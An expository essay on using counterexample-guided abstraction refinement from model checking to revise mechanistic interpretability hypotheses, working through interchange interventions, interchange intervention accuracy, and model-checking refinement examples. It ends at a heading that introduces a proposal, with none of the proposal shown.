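# Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement as a model for revising interpretability hypotheses

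## What an interpretability hypothesis claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. The network passes its input through layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the network can read every activation, but the numbers mean very little to a person. Researchers therefore look for a short algorithm, written in concepts people can follow, that matches what happens inside the network. Any such algorithm is a hypothesis, and the first version is often wrong somewhere.

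Engineers in program verification, the branch of computer science that proves facts about software and hardware, also replace a system too large to examine with a small model that turns out to be wrong in places. They repair it with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a procedure that uses the model's false alarms to decide which details to put back. Whether interpretability researchers can borrow this procedure depends on what their hypotheses claim and how they test them.

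### A high-level model and an alignment

One part of a hypothesis is a high-level model, which consists of a few named variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a high-level model of two-digit addition. The model's input variables hold the tens and ones digits of the two numbers. An intermediate variable, the carry, is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The output variables give the last digit of the sum and the digit or digits before it, which are computed from the tens digits and the carry. The hypothesis is that a language model adds numbers this way, as children learn to do at school.

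Correct answers from a network cannot confirm a hypothesis about how it computes them, because different algorithms can give identical answers. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to take four objects and answer "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One high-level model works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another stores only the identity of the first object and does the rest of the computation in the final step. Both models solve the task perfectly and differ only in their intermediate computations, so researchers have to test the network's internal states to tell them apart.

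To make a claim about the inside of a network, a hypothesis therefore also needs an alignment, a map between the high-level model's variables and the network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines how to build one. The researcher first sorts the network's internal quantities into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for everything the hypothesis ignores. The researcher then gives each variable's group a function that turns its activations into a value of that variable. In the addition case, an alignment might pair the carry with two features of the language model's activations at the second number.

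The functions are obvious for inputs and outputs. For example, the text "17" stands for 17. The function for an intermediate variable is not known beforehand, so Geiger and colleagues build it by running the network and the high-level model on the same inputs. For each input, they map the aligned group's activations to the variable's value. If two inputs produce the same activations but give the variable different values, no such function exists, and the hypothesis does not hold under that alignment.

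### The interchange intervention

Researchers can look for a variable inside a network by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read the variable's value from the activations. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) explain that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, only that the activations contain it. They compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and observe what happens to the output.

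An interchange intervention does this by moving activations from one run of the network into another. The following test of the carry variable uses an example from Mueller and colleagues.

1. Run the network on a base input, "17+25=". It answers 42.
2. Run the network on a source input, "30+47=", and record the activations in the part aligned with the carry.
3. Run the network on the base input again, but overwrite the aligned part with the recorded values. Leave the other activations at that point alone and let the later layers carry on from there.
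4. Make the corresponding change in the high-level model, and compare the two outputs.

In the base input the ones digits are 7 and 5, so the carry is 1. In the source input they are 0 and 7, so the carry is 0. Setting the carry to 0 while keeping the digits of 17 and 25 makes the high-level model output 32. The intervention succeeds if the network also outputs 32 and fails if it outputs 42 or any other number. Because 32 is not the correct answer to either sum, a network without anything like a carry at that site would be unlikely to produce it.

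Other researchers call the same kind of operation activation patching or causal tracing. Some versions of activation patching set activations to zero or add noise to them. An interchange intervention inserts only values that the network computes on some input. Mueller and colleagues note that several researchers regard this as an advantage.

A formula states what has to hold. Let N be the network, H the high-level model, X a high-level variable and Π the part of the activations aligned with X. Let b be the base input and s the source input. Write τ for the translation from the network's inputs and outputs into the terms of the high-level model. Then the hypothesis requires

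τ( N[Π ← Π(s)](b) ) = H[X ← X(τ(s))](τ(b)).

The left side runs the network on b with the source's activations in Π, then translates the output. The right side translates both inputs, then runs the high-level model on the base with the source's value of X. The equation is a commutation condition, meaning that intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network only if a condition of this form holds for every input and every intervention that has a meaning under the alignment, including interventions on several variables at once.

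Networks trained on hard tasks rarely meet such a standard, so researchers report a proportion instead. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

IIA = (tested pairs (b, s) for which the two sides agree) ÷ (all tested pairs).

If every source is identical to its base, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is ordinary accuracy, meaning how often the network and the high-level model give the same answer. When the sources differ from their bases, IIA measures how often the two agree on what the answer would have been if an internal quantity had been different. Mueller and colleagues discard pairs in which the network gets the base or the source wrong, so that arithmetic mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.

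IIA also depends on which pairs a researcher tests. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early paper on the method, concentrates on pairs for which the swap changes the output, to isolate the effect of the intervention. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) write in *PLOT* that high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction. Muratore and Mathis (2026) add in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only the high-level model's output under the intervention. The model's other variables and its rules affect the score only through that output.

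A variable may be carried by a mixture of neurons rather than by a set of whole neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to handle such cases. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes the AND of two bits. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons holds a mixture of both bits. Suppose a researcher aligns the first bit with the first neuron, and takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The high-level model predicts "true" after the swap. In the network, the intervention fails because the first neuron now contributes about 0.60 and the second 0.94, which together fall short of the 1.8 needed for "true". If the researcher undoes the rotation before swapping and restores it afterwards, every intervention succeeds. DAS searches for such rotations by gradient descent, the method used to train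 neural networks. It adjusts only the rotation, so that swapping a chosen number of rotated coordinates reproduces the high-level model's outputs as often as possible. On the four-object task, DAS found an alignment with 100% IIA for the model that checks both pairs, where a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. For the model that stores the first object's identity, DAS never got above 55%, barely better than chance. The researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates, and write down the high-level model before the search can start.

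### An example with three bits

Consider a network that receives three independent fair bits, o1, o2 and o3, and computes

y = (o1 AND o2) OR o3.

The intermediate result o4 = o1 AND o2 is 1 for a quarter of inputs. Suppose the network computes o4 at one site, holds o3 at another, and then combines them. A researcher who doesn't know this might start with the coarsest high-level model, which maps the inputs directly to y with no intermediate variables, and look for a site in the network that carries y. Suppose the researcher chooses a site that actually carries only o3.

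The mistake is easy to make because o3 equals y on seven of the eight possible inputs. A probe that reads y off this site would therefore be right 87.5% of the time. The exception is the input (1, 1, 0), for which y is 1 and o3 is 0.

An interchange intervention at this site replaces the base's o3 with the source's o3 and leaves the base's o4 in place. The network therefore outputs

o4(base) OR o3(source).

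According to the hypothesis, the site carries the whole of y, so the swap should bring over the source's entire answer. The hypothesis predicts

o4(source) OR o3(source).

When o3(source) is 1, both expressions equal 1 and the intervention succeeds. When o3(source) is 0, the network outputs o4(base) while the hypothesis predicts o4(source), and these can differ. For example, with base (0, 0, 0) and source (1, 1, 0), the hypothesis predicts 1, the source's answer. The network combines the 0 at the site with o4(base), which is also 0, and outputs 0.

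With eight possible bases and eight possible sources there are 64 equally likely pairs, which divide up like this:

| o3(source) | o4(base) | o4(source) | Network outputs | Hypothesis predicts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either | either | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The last two rows are the failed interventions. The probabilities give the same figure. The value of o3(source) is 0 half the time, and the two o4 values differ with probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the intervention fails on 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, or 18.75%, of pairs. The IIA is therefore 81.25%.

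For comparison, a site with no influence on the output would score about 53%, because the base and the source give the same answer that often by coincidence. Even for the same network and hypothesis, the IIA also depends on which pairs the researcher tests. If the researcher keeps only the 30 pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a changed output, 9 of them fail and the IIA drops to 70%.

This calculation is idealised and uses clean bits in place of real activations. It follows a task from Li, Tan and colleagues (2026). *Bucketing the Good Apples*, their paper, reports an IIA of about 0.78 for an output-only hypothesis at one site in a small language model.

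Scores in this middle range are common. With DAS, Mueller and colleagues reached at best 65% for the carry variable in Meta's language model Llama-3.1 8B, and 70% for a variable holding the language spoken in a city. They suggested that the carry results were weak because the models may contain no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that linear methods such as DAS cannot isolate. The first explanation would require a new high-level model and the second a new kind of alignment, but the score does not show which is more likely.

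The researcher with the three-bit network is in the same position. An IIA of 81.25% is well above 53%, so the site has something to do with y, but it is below 100%, so the hypothesis is imperfect. The score doesn't show whether to try another site, add a variable, or keep the hypothesis and apply it to fewer inputs. Li and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the usual workflow, which can show that a hypothesis is imperfect but not how to improve it. CEGAR is a possible remedy because it uses each individual failure to look for what the small model left out that allowed the failure.

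## The refinement loop in model checking

CEGAR comes from model checking, a form of program verification in which an algorithm, called a model checker, examines a model of a hardware or software design. The engineer supplies a specification, a property the design should have, written as a logical formula. The model checker either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample, an execution of the design that violates it. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis date the field to 1981, when Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently wrote its founding papers.

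### State explosion

A model checker treats a design as a set of states, each an assignment of values to all of the design's variables, with transitions from each state to those that can come next. *Computer-aided verification* (Clarke and Kurshan, 1996) describes the basic search. The program starts at the initial state, adds every state that can follow, and repeats until no new states appear. It then checks whether every possible sequence of states satisfies the property being verified.

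Model checking is difficult because of the number of states. A design with two variables of four values each and a third variable of two values has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states. Every further on/off variable doubles the total, so a program that stores only 250 bits has at least 2^250 states, or about 10^75. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem.

Since the late 1980s, model checkers have been able to work with whole sets of states at once by representing each set as a formula. The formula "x = 0", for example, stands for all the states in which x is 0. This technique, symbolic model checking, allowed researchers to verify some examples with more than 10^120 states. But it only helps when the formulas stay compact, and for many industrial designs they do not.

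Engineers therefore also simplified their designs by hand before checking them, which took a lot of skill. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) described a way to automate this work. Their 2003 journal article, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, gave the full theory and the proofs.

### Existential abstraction

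The simplified model comes from a function h that maps every state of the system to an abstract state. All the states that h maps to the same abstract state form a class, and the abstract model has one state per class. Two rules determine how it behaves:

- An abstract state is initial if at least one state in its class is initial.
- The abstract model has a transition from class A to class B if at least one state in A has a transition to at least one state in B.

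If R is the system's transition relation and R̂ the abstract one, the second rule is

R̂(A, B) holds if and only if there exist states s and t with h(s) = A, h(t) = B and R(s, t).

The method is called existential abstraction because of the words "there exist". It also requires h to put states in the same class only if they agree on every basic statement in the specification. If one of those statements is "the light is red", no class may contain both a state where it is true and one where it is false.

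These rules ensure that every execution of the system has a matching execution in the abstract model. Take any execution of the system, s1, s2, s3 and so on, and apply h to each state. The class h(s1) is initial because s1 is. The abstract model has a transition from h(s1) to h(s2) because the system has one from s1 to s2, and the same is true of every later step. The basic statements have the same truth values along both executions, so a property that holds on every abstract execution must also hold on every execution of the system.

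The argument works only for universal properties, which concern all executions. Clarke and colleagues write their specifications in ACTL*, a logic that includes "for every path" but not "there exists a path". A property such as "some execution finishes" could be true of the abstract model and false of the system, because the abstract model can have executions that the system lacks. Suppose one state in class B can be reached from class A, and a different state in B leads to class C. The abstract model then has a path from A through B to C, even if no execution of the system takes that path.

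The abstract model is thus an over-approximation, so checking it can produce false alarms but cannot miss a violation of a universal property. An under-approximation removes behaviours, so any violation found in it is real, but the absence of violations proves nothing about the behaviours it leaves out.

Computing the abstract transitions exactly is often impractical. A method that needs less computation abstracts the transition rule of each variable separately and then combines the results. This adds further transitions that the system does not have, which causes more false alarms, but the guarantee still holds because the extra transitions can only add behaviours.

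### A false alarm at a traffic light

Clarke and colleagues illustrate a false alarm with a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that, whatever has happened so far, the light will eventually be red. The real light has this property.

Let h keep red as a class of its own and put green and yellow together in a class named "go". The abstract model then has three transitions:

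- from red to go, because red leads to green
- from go to go, because green leads to yellow
- from go to red, because yellow leads to red.

The transition from go to itself lets the abstract light stay on go forever. The sequence red, go, go, go and so on violates the property, so the model checker returns it as a counterexample. The real light cannot produce this sequence, because it can spend only two steps in the go class before it turns red. A violation that exists in the abstract model but not in the system is called a spurious counterexample. This one arises because h maps both green and yellow to go, and it disappears once the abstract model distinguishes them.

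### The three steps

CEGAR uses spurious counterexamples to find differences of this kind automatically. It has three steps.

1. **Build an initial abstraction.** The program derives a first version of h from the text of the design.
2. **Check the abstract model.** If the property holds there, it holds for the system and the procedure ends. If the model checker finds a counterexample, the program replays it on the system. A successful replay means that the error is real, and the procedure ends by reporting it.
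3. **Refine the abstraction.** If the replay fails, the program splits a class so as to remove the cause of the false alarm, and then returns to step 2.

Clarke and colleagues first collect the basic conditions in the specification and in the design's branching instructions. They put two states in the same class if every condition has the same truth value in both. Suppose x and y can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine combinations of x and y then fall into five classes. For example, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) share a class because all three conditions are false for each. The design takes the same branches from every state in a class, so the classes give an outline of its control flow.

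This method groups combinations of variable values, whereas earlier work on existential abstraction grouped the values of each variable separately. Grouping combinations allows many more abstractions. If x and y have three values each, there are 4^9 = 262,144 functions from their nine combinations to four abstract values, but only 64 of these can be built by mapping x to two values and y to two values independently. To keep the calculation manageable, Clarke and colleagues group variables jointly only if shared conditions link them, and call each such set a variable cluster.

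### Replaying a counterexample

The replay follows the abstract path one class at a time and keeps track of which real states the system could be in. Let the path be A1, A2, …, An. The set S1 contains the initial states in A1. For each later step,

Si = the states in Ai that the system can reach in one transition from Si−1.

If every set up to Sn contains at least one state, the system can follow the whole path and the counterexample is real. If some set is empty, the counterexample is spurious.

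Clarke and colleagues work through a system with twelve states, numbered 1 to 12, which h puts into four classes of three. The model checker returns the abstract path 1-2-3-4, which visits the classes in order. The replay goes as follows:

| Step | States in the class | States the replay reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | S1 = {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | S2 = {4, 5, 6} |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | S3 = {9} |
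| 4 | 10, 11, 12 | S4 is empty |

The system can follow the path as far as state 9, which has no transition into the fourth class. The third class is therefore the failure state, the last abstract state that the replay reaches. Its three members play different parts in the failure:

- State 9 is a dead-end state. The replay reaches it but cannot continue from it along the path.
- State 7 is a bad state. The replay doesn't reach it, but it has a transition into the fourth class. Because of that transition, the abstract model has a step from the third class to the fourth.
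- State 8 is irrelevant. The replay doesn't reach it, and it has no transition into the fourth class.

The false alarm arose because h put 7 and 9 in the same class. The abstract path enters the class at 9 and leaves it from 7, as if they were one state. Putting them in different classes, for instance {9} and {7, 8}, fixes this. The second class then leads only to {9}, which does not lead to the fourth class, so the abstract model no longer contains the path. State 8 could go in either class.

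A failed replay identifies both the class to change and the states within it to separate, but sometimes one split is not enough. In the example, the replay reached every state in the second class. If it had reached only 4 and 5, state 6 might still have had a transition to 7. The refined model would then contain a path through 6 and 7 to the fourth class, and the next replay would fail one step earlier, at the second class, which the loop would then split.

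Some counterexamples, like the one for the traffic light, go on forever. The program cannot replay them in full, so it repeats the looping part a limited number of times. Clarke and colleagues proved that the number of repetitions needed is one more than the number of states in the smallest class on the loop. By then the replay has visited that class more times than the class has states, so it must have visited some state twice, and the system can repeat the path between those two visits forever.

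The go class has two members, so three repetitions are enough for the traffic light. Starting from red, the replay reaches green, then yellow, and then fails because yellow leads to red. Yellow is the dead-end state, and green is the bad state because it has a transition that stays inside the class. The refinement separates them, so the abstract model now has the same states and transitions as the real light.

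### Choosing how to split a class

With a single variable, separating 9 from 7 is simple. Real designs have many variables, and Clarke and colleagues split the values of each variable, or each cluster of variables, separately. Each class then combines one group of values from each variable or cluster, so dividing a group divides every class that includes it. There may be many ways to separate the dead-end states from the bad ones, and some produce far more classes than others. The best choice is the coarsest refinement, which adds the fewest classes and so keeps the abstract model small.

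In another of their examples, the failure state covers nine combinations of two variables, v1 and v2:

| | v1 = 3 | v1 = 4 | v1 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 = 7 | bad | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| v2 = 8 | dead-end | irrelevant | bad |
| v2 = 9 | irrelevant | dead-end | dead-end |

The task is to group the columns and the rows so that no class contains both a dead-end state and a bad state. One solution groups the columns as {3, 4} and {5} and keeps all three rows separate, which gives six classes. Another groups the columns as {3} and {4, 5} and the rows as {7, 9} and {8}, which gives four classes, the fewest of any valid refinement.

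The program chooses using an algorithm called PolyRefine, which takes one variable at a time and compares its values in pairs. For each value, the algorithm lists the settings of the other variables that produce a dead-end state. It keeps two values together if their lists are the same and separates them otherwise.

In the table, v1 = 3 gives a dead-end state only when v2 is 8, while v1 = 4 and v1 = 5 do so only when v2 is 9. PolyRefine therefore keeps 4 and 5 together and separates 3. Row 7 has no dead-end states, row 8 has one at v1 = 3, and row 9 has them at v1 = 4 and v1 = 5, so the algorithm keeps all three rows apart. It ends up with six classes, two more than necessary.

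The irrelevant states cause this waste because PolyRefine in effect treats them as bad. It therefore separates dead-end states from irrelevant states that could safely have stayed with them. When a class has no irrelevant states, PolyRefine always finds the coarsest refinement. In that case, if two values have different lists, some dead-end state and some bad state differ only in that value, so any valid refinement has to separate the two values.

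Finding the coarsest refinement is NP-hard when there are irrelevant states, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. Clarke and colleagues proved this by a reduction from partition into cliques, a known hard problem. That problem is to decide whether the vertices of a graph can be divided into at most K groups so that an edge joins every two vertices in the same group.

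The proof represents a graph as a refinement problem, using a table with one row and one column for each point. The diagonal entries are bad states. Any other entry is irrelevant if a line joins its row's point to its column's point, and a dead-end state if no line does. Two columns can merge unless some row has a bad state in one and a dead-end state in the other. For the columns of points i and j, this conflict can occur only in rows i and j, which contain the diagonal entries, and it occurs exactly when no line joins i to j. A set of columns can therefore merge into one if and only if lines join all of its points to one another. A method for finding the smallest number of merged columns would therefore also solve the clique problem. A few extra rows and columns prevent the rows from merging, which extends the proof to refinements that group both.

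Clarke and colleagues add that even getting close to the smallest size is infeasible in general, again unless P = NP. They accept a refinement that may be larger than necessary. This can take more time and memory, but the answer is still correct because the refined model remains an over-approximation and the program still replays every counterexample.

### Why the loop ends

The loop always terminates on a finite system, because each refinement splits a class and every class must contain at least one state. Twelve states in four classes, for example, allow at most eight refinements. If every class is split down to a single state, the abstract model is identical to the system and no counterexample can be spurious. On programs with infinitely many states, the loop may run forever.

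Clarke and colleagues also proved that the method is complete for specifications whose counterexamples are finite paths or loops. For any such specification, the procedure finds an abstract model that satisfies the specification if and only if the system does. The theorem does not cover ACTL* specifications whose counterexamples are more complicated than a single path or loop.

Neither result limits the time or memory the loop can use. A large design can exhaust a computer's memory long before the loop runs out of classes to split, so the method is useful only if a few refinements are usually enough.

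### A test on an industrial chip

The largest test in the 2003 article suggests that they can be. The aim was to verify how a Fujitsu multimedia processor transfers data over its internal connections, or buses. Two leading model checkers of the time failed on it. Clarke and colleagues' program abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables and completed the verification after three refinement steps. It also exposed a subtle error that nobody had found before.

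Before the automatic method began, people had already cut the chip's description from about 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600. The team left out three operational units that did not matter for the bus transfers, and Fujitsu's engineers then removed the parts that only carry data. The reduced version had roughly 500 latches, the circuit elements that each store one bit. The result therefore shows that CEGAR can finish a simplification that experts have started, but not that it could have handled the original chip alone.

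On smaller designs, Clarke and colleagues compared their program with a standard model checker using a simpler reduction, which discards variables that cannot affect the property. The speedup varied widely. The new method was about 40 times faster on one industrial design and about four times faster on a model of a PCI bus, a standard connection inside computers. On a small guidance system, it reduced the running time by only about 14%. Building the abstract model sometimes took more memory than building the model with the simpler reduction, but checking it took much less.

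### Adding whole variables

Robert Kurshan of Bell Laboratories used spurious counterexamples for refinement before Clarke and colleagues did. His method, localization reduction, keeps or drops entire variables. It starts with a few variables closely connected to the specification and leaves all the others free to take any value at any step. Free variables allow everything the real ones do and more, so the model is again an over-approximation. If a counterexample is spurious, the algorithm restores more variables, each with its full behaviour.

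Suppose a design has a counter that runs from 0 to 255, but only whether the counter is zero matters. Localization reduction can either leave the counter free or restore all 256 values, while splitting classes can produce an abstract counter with just two values, zero and non-zero. Clarke and Kurshan use the same grouping to illustrate homomorphic reduction, a more general framework that Kurshan formalised in 1987.

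Restoring whole variables can still work very well. Clarke and Kurshan report on a component of a digital television chip with 1,500 latches. Engineers at Bell Laboratories wanted to know whether its internal buffers could overflow. They specified which parts of the component were probably important, and the verification program adjusted the reduced model from there. In about 90 seconds, it found a way for a buffer to overflow. After the engineers corrected the error, the program proved that overflow was impossible by searching 2.5 million states, compared with an estimated 10^30 in the full model.

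Clarke and colleagues argue that splitting classes keeps the abstract model smaller, because each refinement makes only a small local change. Small changes can also mean more rounds of refinement. In *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking* (2002), Barner, Geist and Gringauze chose to work with whole variables because, in their view, the more general kind of abstraction needs more rounds and brings little benefit.

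Barner and colleagues at IBM also found a problem with the replay. The abstract model may be small, but the replay runs on the full system and keeps track of every state that matches the abstract path. When they tried the methods of Clarke and colleagues on IBM's industrial designs of the time, most attempts ended in state explosion. They changed the replay to restore the missing variables in layers and run the counterexample on each more detailed model in turn, so their program can often detect a failure before it reaches the full design. The program can also follow only some of the matching states and go back to try others if it cannot continue from those. With these changes, they verified circuits they could not handle before.

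## Assigning the roles: abstraction, specification and counterexample in a neural network

To run CEGAR on a neural network, a researcher must decide what corresponds to each part of the procedure. Some of these assignments are easy. The network is the system, and the high-level model is the abstract model. The alignment corresponds to the function h, because it sorts activations into classes, one for each value of a high-level variable. An interchange intervention resembles the replay, because it checks whether the network does what the high-level model predicts.

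The specification is harder to place. CEGAR has three parties, the system, the abstract model and the specification, and every counterexample that Clarke and colleagues consider is a violation of the specification. An interchange test usually has only two, a network and a high-level model. When their outputs differ, neither has violated a property, so the failure could count as a false alarm or as a real error. The answer depends on what the researcher takes as the specification:

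| Specification | What a failed intervention means | What the analyst does next |
|---|---|---|
| None | The high-level model's prediction was a false alarm | Keep the hypothesis and split one of its classes |
| The claim that the high-level model abstracts the network | The claim is false | Reject the hypothesis and find one that fits every test so far |
| A separate property of the network | A reported violation of the property was a false alarm, if the failure came from replaying one | Refine the hypothesis and check the property again |

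### Treating the prediction as a false alarm

The simplest option is to omit the specification and treat the high-level model's predicted run as the spurious one. In the three-bit example, the network computes (o1 AND o2) OR o3, and the researcher has aligned y with a site that carries only o3. With base (0, 0, 0) and source (1, 1, 0), the high-level model predicts 1 but the network outputs 0, so the model has a run that the network cannot reproduce.

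The analyst then looks for states that the hypothesis wrongly grouped together. The value y = 1 covers five inputs. Four of them have o3 = 1, and swapping in their activations makes the network output 1 whatever the base is. The fifth, (1, 1, 0), has o3 = 0, and its activations do not have this effect. In CEGAR's terms, (1, 1, 0) gives the dead-end state, the other four give the bad states that made the prediction look possible, and the refinement separates the two kinds of state.

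Li and colleagues use failures in much the same spirit, as evidence about which distinctions a hypothesis lacks.

Without a specification, however, the loop can never report a real error, and it has no criterion for stopping early. CEGAR stops as soon as it has proved or refuted the property, even if the abstract model is still crude in other respects. An analyst who treats every failure as a false alarm has to continue until no failures are left, or choose a level of accuracy that is good enough.

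Another mismatch is that a spurious run in CEGAR is always an extra one, because the abstract model includes everything the system can do. In the failed intervention above, the high-level model predicts a 1 but the network outputs a 0, so the model has an extra run and is also missing a real one.

### Treating the hypothesis as the specification

Exact abstraction requires the network and the high-level model to agree for all base and source inputs. This is a universal property, so a researcher can use it as the specification, and a single failed intervention refutes it. The failure is not spurious, because the researcher observed it on the network itself.

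When engineers find a real error, they usually correct the system, but an interpretability researcher changes the hypothesis rather than the network. The loop therefore resembles two methods for constructing programs and automata more than it resembles CEGAR.

In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner proposes a program and a verifier looks for a counterexample, a case in which the program breaks its specification. The learner then proposes a program that handles every counterexample found so far, and they repeat these steps until the verifier finds no more.

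Dana Angluin's L* algorithm learns an unknown set of strings by building a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts some strings and rejects others. The algorithm queries a teacher about whether particular strings belong to the set and whether its current automaton is correct. It adds a state whenever the teacher returns a string that the automaton misclassifies.

In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) describe both methods as exchanges between a learner and an oracle that answers the learner's questions. They note that the original version of CEGIS used a reference program as the specification and a partial program, or sketch, to define the candidates. In interpretability, the network could serve as the reference program, and the sketch would be a high-level model with some rules left blank.

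A learner of this kind has more freedom than CEGAR, which can only split classes. Because the site in the three-bit example carries o3, the researcher should align it with o3 instead of y. Grouping the inputs by y puts (1, 1, 0) with the four inputs that have o3 = 1. Grouping them by o3 puts it with the three inputs that have y = 0. Splitting can't turn the first grouping into the second, because it never brings separated inputs together. A learner can propose the second grouping if it fits the recorded tests.

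L* also uses its counterexamples in a way that resembles an interchange intervention. In an example from the University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, the target set contains the strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first automaton has one state and rejects every string, so the teacher returns the counterexample bbb, which is in the set.

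In this automaton, reading b leads to the same state as reading nothing. L* tests whether this is correct by replacing the first b in the string with nothing. The result, bb, is not in the set, so reading b and reading nothing must lead to different states. The algorithm adds a state for b and stores bb as the test that distinguishes it from the starting state. With a longer counterexample, L* uses a binary search to find a point where such a replacement changes whether the string is in the set.

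The corresponding interchange intervention uses a source input with the same high-level value as the base input. If the hypothesis is right, swapping the activations should not change the output. If the output changes, the hypothesis has merged two activations that the network treats differently.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because the teacher always knows whether the automaton is correct. Jha and Seshia distinguish correctness queries, where the oracle must return a counterexample if the candidate is wrong, from counterexample queries, where it may fail to find one. A batch of interchange interventions can answer only a counterexample query. Even if all of them succeed, the hypothesis may still fail on a pair the researcher did not try.

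### Checking a separate property

The researcher can also choose a specification that is unrelated to the hypothesis. Suppose a network screens loan applications, and the property is that its decision never depends on the applicant's sex. The researcher first checks this property on the high-level model. A violation is a pair of predicted runs whose inputs differ only in the applicant's sex but which end in different decisions.

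The researcher then gives the network the same two applications. If its decisions also differ, the violation is real and the loop ends. If they don't, the violation is spurious and the researcher refines the high-level model. The procedure now has the same three roles and two kinds of counterexample as CEGAR. For a property about internal variables, the researcher would test the network with interchange interventions.

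Checking a separate property also limits how much the researcher has to repair. The high-level model can be wrong about how the network handles income without raising a false alarm about sex. In CEGAR, such errors are safe to leave alone because the abstract model cannot miss a violation. An ordinary high-level model lacks this guarantee, so its error about income could hide a case in which sex does matter.

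Engineers have a method that works with this kind of fallible model. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, set out to verify systems whose internal structure is unknown. In the version that Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, evaluated, a learning algorithm builds a deterministic model from experiments on the system, and a model checker compares it with the specification. There are two cases:

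- **The model violates the specification.** The program replays the violation on the system. If the system behaves as predicted, the error is real. Otherwise, the learning algorithm uses the run to improve the model.
- **The model satisfies the specification.** The program tests the model against the system, because the model may be wrong in a way that hides an error. A failed test goes back to the learning algorithm. If every test passes, the program reports only that it found no evidence of a violation.

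Pellen and colleagues tested the method on 77 models of real communication protocols and controllers. Where the full model could be learned, checking each intermediate model found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when checking only the full model. On a difficult set of industrial benchmarks, the method found 94% of the violations. An imperfect deterministic model can therefore be very good at finding errors.

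Proving that no counterexample exists is much harder. Pellen and colleagues point out that certainty about a learned model requires strong and typically unrealistic assumptions, such as a known limit on the number of states. Even with such a limit, the number of experiments can be enormous. Peled and colleagues show this with an automaton that works like a combination lock. It reaches its last state only after one exact sequence of inputs, and any wrong input sends it back to the start. With p possible inputs and n states, there are p^(n−1) sequences to rule out, or 10,000 for a lock with ten possible digits and five states.

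Unlike a black-box tester, an interpretability researcher can look inside the network. But a sample of interchange interventions can still miss a rare combination, as black-box tests can.

### Why proofs about the high-level model do not carry over

CEGAR can rule out violations because it derives the abstract model from the system. Interpretability researchers usually write the high-level model's rules themselves and test them afterwards. These rules are deterministic, so each combination of values has one outcome. If some activations in a class lead to a different outcome, the high-level model omits that outcome and is therefore not an over-approximation.

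The rule y = o3, used as a high-level model of the three-bit network, gives the right output for seven of the eight inputs. In this model the output never depends on o1, and a model checker would prove this immediately. But the property is false of the network, where changing the input from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1.

The problem would disappear if the high-level model were exact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) defines abstraction by a commutation condition, like the one for interchange interventions, and requires equality.

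Grumberg, in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, explains that if two models can match each other's every step, they satisfy exactly the same formulas of CTL*, a logic that covers both universal and existential properties. If the abstract model over-approximates the system, meaning that it can match every step of the system but may also take extra ones, only universal properties are guaranteed to carry over, and only from the abstract model to the system. A deterministic high-level model that fails some interventions satisfies neither condition.

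An example from Geiger and colleagues shows that the usual definition of causal abstraction would reject an over-approximation. In their low-level model, X is 0 and Y is X + 2, so Y is 2. If X were 1, Y would be 3. They merge the two values of X into one, and the resulting model allows Y to be 2 or 3. They conclude that this model is not an abstraction of the original, which produces only 2. A verification engineer would accept the extra value because the model still includes the real value.

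### Letting a rule return a set

One possible repair replaces each single outcome with a set containing every outcome the network can produce for that class. The construction below is a proposal that combines existing ideas, not an established interpretability method.

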